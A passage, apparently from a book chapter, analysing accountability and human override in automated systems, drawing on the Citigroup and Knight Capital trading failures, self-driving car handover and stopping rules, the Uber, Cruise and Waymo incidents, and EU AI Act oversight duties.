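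A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That click is hard to excuse entirely, since the total shown was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. But someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click is probably used to dismissing them. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on a Citigroup desk closed a similar box and explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data.

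The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. Even so, a European share index fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. At 09:07 the trader noticed a rapidly growing position in the wrong direction on the desk's risk screen, and cancelled the basket at 09:10:30 after several attempts. The firm lost $48 million.

### The missing block and the missing monitors

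Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident, and the firm added one there 11 days after it happened.

That block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would have let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, which is about 67 times what the trader intended and more than the firm sold that morning. Lowering the limit would catch more mistakes but also stop more genuine baskets. Citigroup did cut its limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, so an error just under the basket limit would face another check.

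Staff had also weakened a control that suspended selling when a share's price moved too far. They had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The bypass on the Deepwater Horizon lasted even longer. In both cases, people relaxed a control for an understandable reason and didn't set a date to reconsider it.

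The desk that normally monitored the algorithm had staff on leave, and it handed its duties to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the basket reached the warning box. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were busy calling other trading desks, reading newswires and answering clients' questions about why the market had fallen.

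The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The handover assigned the task, but to a desk that didn't ordinarily do it and had its own client work as well. Porter and colleagues would ask whether the covering desk could do the task with the support available. The FCA found that the desk that handed over its duties was understaffed, with one position vacant for a year despite the firm's efforts to fill it.

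Citigroup's managers had reason to know about such problems. In August 2020, internal auditors reported that in two of the firm's order systems, including the one the trader later used, nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders hadn't known they needed approval.

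The PRA criticised Citigroup's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. By the end of the period under investigation, in May 2022, the firm had fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had reported, but the block on the basket's total value was still missing.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it installed new software on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server. No second person checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

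The missed server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program originally counted how many shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that orders carrying that signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending more orders because it could no longer detect that the customer's order was complete.

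From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

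Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because Power Peg started running on those servers too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

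That averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Suppose someone had thought there was only a 10% chance that the router was malfunctioning. Disconnecting it for ten minutes would have avoided an expected loss of about $10 million (10% of $100 million), so it would have been worthwhile unless the interruption cost more. Nobody at Knight knew the loss rate that morning, and disconnecting would have delayed customers' orders. But Knight could have done the calculation in advance, using a range of possible losses, and turned it into an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

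The SEC found that Knight's controls violated the market access rule and fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost it. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first time it had enforced the rule.

### When blocking an order causes the loss

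A hard block can also cause a loss. In May 2018, another Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares for a client at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit.

Monitoring staff noticed that the exchange had rejected the purchase. They resubmitted it as two smaller orders, not knowing there was a matching sale. The first, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time and the second did not. Staff found the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

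The exchange's limit treated each order separately, so it blocked one and allowed the other, although each was safe only if the other went through. Allowing both or blocking both would have been better. The monitoring software didn't link the orders, and the trader hadn't told the monitoring staff about the trade. An AI agent that needs approval at each step of a task could have the same problem, for example if a person approves a payment but the system blocks the matching refund.

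The Prudential Regulation Authority included this incident among the firm's breaches. Its rule covers systems that send erroneous orders "or otherwise" contribute to a disorderly market, so it can cover some harm that starts with a blocked order. The regulators wrote much less about the ordinary cost of unnecessary blocks, such as the worse price a customer gets when a genuine order is delayed. Staff do care about these costs and loosen controls that interrupt trading too often, as the raised threshold at Citigroup shows.

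### What the fines establish

The two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London firm about £61.6 million in total. Both started from revenue, applied a percentage for seriousness, adjusted it for other factors and took off 30% because the firm settled early. In millions of pounds, the calculations were:

FCA: 480.8 × 15% × 55% × 70% ≈ 27.77

PRA: 242 × 25% × 80% × 70% = 33.88

The FCA based its fine on revenue from May 2013 onward, when the New York desk got its hard block, so the firm paid more for each year the London desk went without one. The PRA used revenue from 2021 only. The FCA says Citigroup did not dispute the findings. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its Algorithmic Trading rules.

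This made the firm accountable in Bovens's sense. Individual accountability would have required a particular manager to explain why London lacked the block and to risk some consequence for the answer. Neither notice names a manager responsible for the missing control or describes action against one. Someone at Citigroup may still have faced consequences, because the regulators would normally announce a penalty against an individual in a separate notice, and an employer can discipline staff privately. But the fines aren't evidence that the Senior Managers Regime worked.

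There are good reasons to fine the firm. The failure is a clear case of the problem of many hands, because it involved the people who designed the warning box, those who set the limits, the managers who received the audits and the staff who missed the alerts. A firm can also pay a sum that no employee could, and punishing only the trader would have been unfair.

But the fine affects a manager only indirectly, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a lost promotion. The firm may bear most of the harm, while the manager who decides whether to spend money on a new control bears a tiny share. The firm already had a strong financial reason to avoid a $48 million loss, yet in nine years it hadn't copied a block from New York to London. A larger fine might help less than giving one manager the job of comparing the two desks' controls and the authority to change them.

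Knight's case is a more direct test of naming an individual, because the rule required the firm's chief executive to certify its controls. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It was defective because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it. The SEC charged only Knight in the order.

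Better wording would probably have made no difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, and they and the chief executive all believed that Knight complied. The reviews behind the certificates did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A chief executive who expected to be held personally responsible for a router failure might have asked about that, or might only have asked for more signatures.

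## Self-driving vehicles: handing back control and stopping in the road

A car keeps moving when its driving software switches off. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that the likely cause was a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The check was meant for safety, but it shut down the software when nothing else was driving the car.

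Engineers therefore have to plan what happens once the software can't go on. In a level 3 car, on the usual industry scale published by the engineering body SAE International, a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. A level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop without help from anyone on board, since it may be empty. The stopped state is called a "minimal risk condition", but it can still be dangerous if the car is standing in a motorway lane at night rather than parked at the kerb.

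A level 3 car also needs a way to stop, because the person may not respond. Under an SAE proposal for UN guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds of car must aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. A car with ordinary driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, is neither kind. Under the UN regulation on these systems, the driver remains responsible.

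### Ten seconds to take the wheel

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for cars that hand control back to the driver. It covers systems that drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

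Suppose a car is doing 130 km/h when its sensors pick up roadworks it can't handle. It must issue a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over. The table shows what happens if the driver doesn't react.

| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning and adds a sound or vibration. Suspends any film or email on its built-in screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning more insistent |
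| Up to 10 seconds | Keeps driving, and deals with other traffic |
| From 10 seconds | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| About 19 seconds | Stands still and does not move off again without the driver |

The last time is calculated for this example, assuming the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, it travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds and another 163 metres during nine seconds of braking. From 60 km/h the whole sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

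The driver can override the system at any stage shown in the table. Some cars can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder, while others stop in their current lane.

The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take back control. If the handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must signal the driver early enough that it can still stop before the exit. After a severe failure, it can begin the stopping manoeuvre at once. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

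The regulation also requires a data recorder, which helps investigators reconstruct the exchanges between the system and the driver and establish who had control at a given second. These records don't determine liability, because the regulation sets conditions for approving vehicles and leaves the driver's duties to national law.

### The global regulation is still a draft

A much broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general, including vehicles with nobody at the wheel. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still describes it as a draft and gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

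The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries with a different certification system, such as the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the American delegate said in January that her government intended to publish the draft for public comment.

Both texts depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars already on the road. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones, adds that the manufacturer must manage handovers and provide safe fallback manoeuvres. The framework also assumes that a car's software won't change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road. This removes one source of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the manufacturer had a chance to test the software that was running when the car hit someone.

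According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a person as its fallback would have to check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car would have to stop itself. The new regulation would therefore keep the basic sequence of Regulation 157 and apply it to many more roads and vehicles.

### Who answers in Britain and Germany

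The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must keep the vehicle driving safely and legally after it is sold. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

If the car may need to hand back control, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". This person must be fit to drive but is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, for instance, the user hasn't committed an offence. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and where the car is parked.

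A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which must detect problems and respond to them. If a robotaxi broke down across a junction, the operator would therefore be responsible for dealing with it from the start, even if the self-driving entity's software caused the breakdown.

Since 2017, German law, by contrast, has treated anyone who switches on a level 3 system as the driver, even while the system steers. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that they should.

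| Stage | UK under the 2024 Act | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The system is driving | The self-driving entity answers for the driving. The user has immunity | The user is still the driver but may look away. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even without fault |
| The car has asked the user to take over | The immunity continues for the time allowed | The user must take over without delay |
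| The time has run out and nobody has responded | The user loses the immunity. The entity still answers for whether the car can stop safely | The user answers for failing to respond |
| The user is driving | The user | The user, with the keeper still liable for injuries |

A British user-in-charge regains responsibility when the time allowed for taking back control runs out, even if they are asleep, whereas in aviation a controller regains it only after an acknowledgement. The British rule gives users a good reason to stay awake, but for several seconds it makes a person responsible for a car that the software is still braking.

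The British arrangement was still mostly a plan in late 2026. The government intended to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and announced pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then under a separate permit scheme. Meanwhile, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first when a car on an official list causes an accident while driving itself. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says cars approved under Regulation 157 for British roads should qualify for the list, although ministers decide case by case.

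Germany's rules are already in force, including a 2021 law on vehicles that need no driver. Each of these vehicles must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can work from a control room. If a driverless shuttle stops behind a broken-down van and can pass it only by crossing a solid white line, the shuttle proposes the manoeuvre and sends its sensor data to the supervisor. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. After the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and do whatever is needed to secure the scene.

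This comes closer to a responsibility anchor than anything else in road traffic law, because one person, the supervisor, has the authority to approve and to stop, and has duties covering both. But if the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must stop instead of carrying it out.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must arrange the supervision and is liable for injuries regardless of fault. The supervisor is liable only for his or her own carelessness. Since the law doesn't require continuous watching, one supervisor can cover several vehicles, but can realistically carry out the duties only if few of them need help at once.

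### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car relied on a safety driver to watch the road and step in unprompted. It was not designed to alert the driver early enough to take over.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

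Uber had added that delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Both choices reduced unnecessary braking but relied on the safety driver to catch whatever the software then missed. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car.

The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

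Writers on automation often give this case as an example of a moral crumple zone. That slightly understates the responsibility of the driver, whose only job was to watch the road. But Uber's only safeguard against its own braking delay was an attentive driver, and no criminal court ever asked anyone at the company to justify relying on one tired or bored person.

### The Cruise car that moved again

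Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to run a 24-hour commercial service in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the only formal sanction available to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

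On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise later said in its recall notice that, after certain collisions, its software could try to leave the traffic lane when the car should have stayed put. Clearing the lane is sensible in most breakdowns, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car. The designers had in effect told the car both to stop after a crash and to get out of the way, and the software chose between these instructions based on a mistaken classification of the impact. The "Keep Warm" heater had the same kind of conflict, although in that case someone could have noticed it on paper.

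Cruise was responsible for the movement under several rules. Federal law required it to recall the software. The permit rules let the DMV act against a manufacturer whose cars were unsafe or that misrepresented safety information, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on both grounds. It claimed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing the video at a meeting only up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this account, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

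Much less regulation covered cars that were standing still. California law required the driver in an injury crash to stop at the scene, but this car had no driver whom an officer could tell about the requirement. For the cars that had frozen at junctions in August, the DMV could either impose a penalty that would close the business or make an informal request.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi service.

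### Waiting for an answer at dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction until somebody answers. Liu proposes this kind of default-block for AI agents.

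In its written answers to the state utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First traffic lights go dark. The cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars, because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
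| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had nothing to do with the lights, because Waymo also counted cars held up by ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's percentage well.

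Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long, but if 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes for an answer. These figures are invented because Waymo refused to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

The stops also made one another worse. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could depend on freeing another first. The stopping threshold in the first section treated C, the cost of stopping, as fixed, but here it depends on how many cars have already stopped. A precautionary pause of a few minutes causes little disruption when one car stops at one junction, but a car that considers only its own junction will keep treating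 the disruption as small even when hundreds of cars have stopped.

City officials gave the most specific evidence of harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The city's emergency management director testified that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative conceded at a regulator's conference on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo was more guarded in its written answer three weeks later, declining to speculate about what first responders had experienced and mentioning two cars that first responders had moved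 by hand.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. Somebody at the company needed to notice by about 5 p.m. that the design no longer suited the conditions, but the service ran for another 55 minutes.

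If one of these cars had driven through a dark junction and hit someone, Waymo would have faced a crash report, a possible recall, a lawsuit and a threat to its permit. The clearest rule on standing still was a 2024 decision by the utilities regulator, which required companies to report stops of two minutes or more but set no penalty for them. Waymo lost fares and goodwill that evening, but most of the harm fell on other people, including whoever was waiting for the ambulance. A company in that position can be expected to build cars that wait too readily.

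Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. These changes should help, but one decision now affects every car in the region, so a mistake in the marking could send many cars through junctions where they should have asked. The company told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules in that proceeding. Koopman disagreed about regulation in general, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

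### What California changed in 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, through a process that began well before the blackout. The DMV previously had to choose between suspending a company's permit and asking the company to act. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car.

Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as moving responsibility from "nonexistent drivers" to manufacturers. The Assembly paper gives the power's start date as 1 January 2026, but Inside Global Tech gives 1 July, which fits better with rules adopted in April.

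The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must then send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. According to the California State Assembly paper, officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report itself. The notice also has no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. Koopman is less concerned about the missing penalty. He says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping a record of violations may be enough if somebody acts on it.

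It is unclear whether the notices cover a car that blocks a junction. The Assembly paper says they apply to any violation of the state's vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance, which would include obstruction. But the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), mentions only "moving violations".

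The rules for emergencies are firmer. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and their remote staff must be able to immobilise a car. A local emergency official can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The manufacturer is responsible for carrying out the official's order and risks its permit if cars stay in or enter the area.

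The industry got several changes to the draft. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records comments that the draft's version of these closures went further than the statute behind them. The department agreed, and the final definition requires the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. The manufacturer's duty is to send the instruction, which is easier to guarantee than keeping the area clear of its vehicles. Companies also complained that the draft gave remote assistants duties that didn't match industry standards, and the department adopted SAE's definition. A remote assistant may now advise a car or give it a new goal, but only a "remote driver" may drive it.

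San Francisco officials raised more basic objections at a hearing in March 2026. They said that removing stranded robotaxis wasn't the city's job and that Waymo's response times were unacceptably slow. Waymo's representatives accepted that first responders were doing too much of the removal work. The 30-second rule covers how quickly a company must answer the phone, but not how many people it needs to clear 300 cars.

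California also replaced its reports on when the automation disengaged. Companies that are still testing must now report hard braking on faster roads, and these reports will include some unnecessary stops as well as necessary ones. This matters because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, although the figure doesn't show how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily.

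All permit holders must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if the car was in a traffic lane and a person had to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour, then drives off once a remote assistant answers its request, is not an immobilization. Under that definition, more than 1,500 of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the blackout would go unreported to the DMV, and only the utilities regulator's separate count would include them.

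## The EU AI Act: the provider builds the stop control and the deployer assigns its user

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems in many industries, from hiring software to medical devices, while California's rules cover one kind of machine. The Act requires the organisation that develops a system to make it possible for people to overrule or stop it, and the organisation that uses the system to choose those people. Most of these duties take effect in December 2027 or later.

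### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* explains. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. If a shop chain buys software to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The recruiter who operates the software for the chain is normally neither provider nor deployer.

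An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, such as a lift, or be such a product itself. Alternatively, its purpose may be listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as Annex III examples.

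A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person approve each result. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft European Commission guidelines under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

### Disregard, override, interrupt

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

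- Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

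At the shop chain, a recruiter can disregard the software by ignoring a score, override it by interviewing someone it rejected, or reverse it by withdrawing a rejection. Each of these actions affects one applicant, while the stop button affects everyone whose application is waiting, including those the software would have ranked correctly.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out, so it determines much of the overseer's practical power before the deployer chooses anyone for the role. The provider must also work out what a safe state is, since Article 14 doesn't define one.

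Article 14 gives overseers the ability to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to check each output before it takes effect. Article 14(5) makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. As with the two pressure sensors that must agree before the pump trips, this default-block lets fewer false matches through but holds up more true ones. That trade-off is reasonable when a false match could get an innocent person arrested, but it is harder to justify when the police are looking for a missing child.

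The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can most easily lead to someone losing their freedom, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

### Choosing the overseer and suspending the system

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For example, a recruiter who needs a manager's signature to interview an applicant the system rejected arguably lacks that authority.

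The Act places legal duties on providers and deployers, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching them, but it creates no separate duty for the employee who oversees the system. That person's obligations come from the employment contract and, in some fields, from professional rules. In the terms of the first section, the overseer has role responsibility and some authority, while the deployer faces the penalty. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator by blaming a recruiter it never trained, although it may still be able to dismiss the recruiter.

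A deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for products. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

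This duty doesn't include weighing the risk against the harm of suspension. For a hiring tool that may not matter much, because people can read applications instead. Software that sets the priority of emergency calls is also on the Annex III list, and suspending it on a busy night could delay ambulances. Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to have a substitute ready.

Under *Article 20* of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must itself immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause, together with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. Disabling a system could stop it at hundreds of employers that have noticed no problem.

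Providers must also have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft European quality management standard that includes such a framework. The framework is the part of the Act's scheme closest to responsibility anchoring inside the provider, but the company still chooses which manager can withdraw a product.

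### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A contract can allocate the duties differently when the deployer puts its name on a system.

The third route to becoming a provider is the easiest to take by accident. Suppose the shop chain has a general-purpose AI assistant for writing emails, and someone in the personnel department sets it up as an agent that sifts CVs. Data Protection Report lists creating such an agent among the ways to become a provider. The chain must then both build the stop control and assign its user.

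The assistant's developer stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to help the chain by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving the chain access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, so developers have a reason to put that restriction in their terms. A chain that ignores the restriction would have all the provider's duties, without a right under Article 25 to the information needed to carry them out.

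These roles also fit some businesses poorly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model.

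### A wrongly rejected applicant

Suppose in 2028 the chain buys new hiring software. Ana applies for a job as a store manager. She is well qualified, but she spent two years looking after a child, and the software marks down gaps in employment. It recommends rejecting her, and the recruiter accepts the recommendation. Three months later the chain notices the software has rejected women with such gaps far more often than similar men, and suspends it.

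| Step | Duty under the Act | The overseer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The provider must test for bias, design for oversight and write instructions | None yet |
| Before use | The chain must assign a competent, trained recruiter with authority and support, and make sure applicants know about the software | Learn how the software works and where it fails |
| The software recommends rejecting Ana | The provider answers for whether the software meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and oversight | Review the result as the chain has instructed |
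| The recruiter lets the result stand | The chain answers for its choice of recruiter and for the training, authority and support it provided | Explain the decision to the chain |
| The chain sees the pattern | The chain must suspend the software and inform the provider and the authority | Report what the reviews showed |
| The provider learns of the problem | The provider must investigate, take whatever corrective action is needed and inform those affected by it | Help the chain supply examples |

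The recruiter's mistake doesn't by itself prove that the chain broke Article 26. A competent person with enough time can still make a bad decision, and the article doesn't require every decision to be right. A breach would be much clearer if the recruiter had no training or had been told never to overrule the software.

Suppose the chain stops all hiring for three weeks while it decides what to do. Marek, whom the software had ranked highly, loses a seasonal job because the season ends before anyone reads his application. Articles 20 and 26 give him no claim against the chain or the provider. The chain had to suspend the software, but it could have continued hiring by having people read the applications. It chose to stop the whole process, and it answers for that decision as any employer would. Marek would usually get nothing unless the chain had already promised him the job or the delay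 discriminated against a protected group. A public employer might also have to explain the delay under administrative law.

### Thirty-six seconds for each rejection

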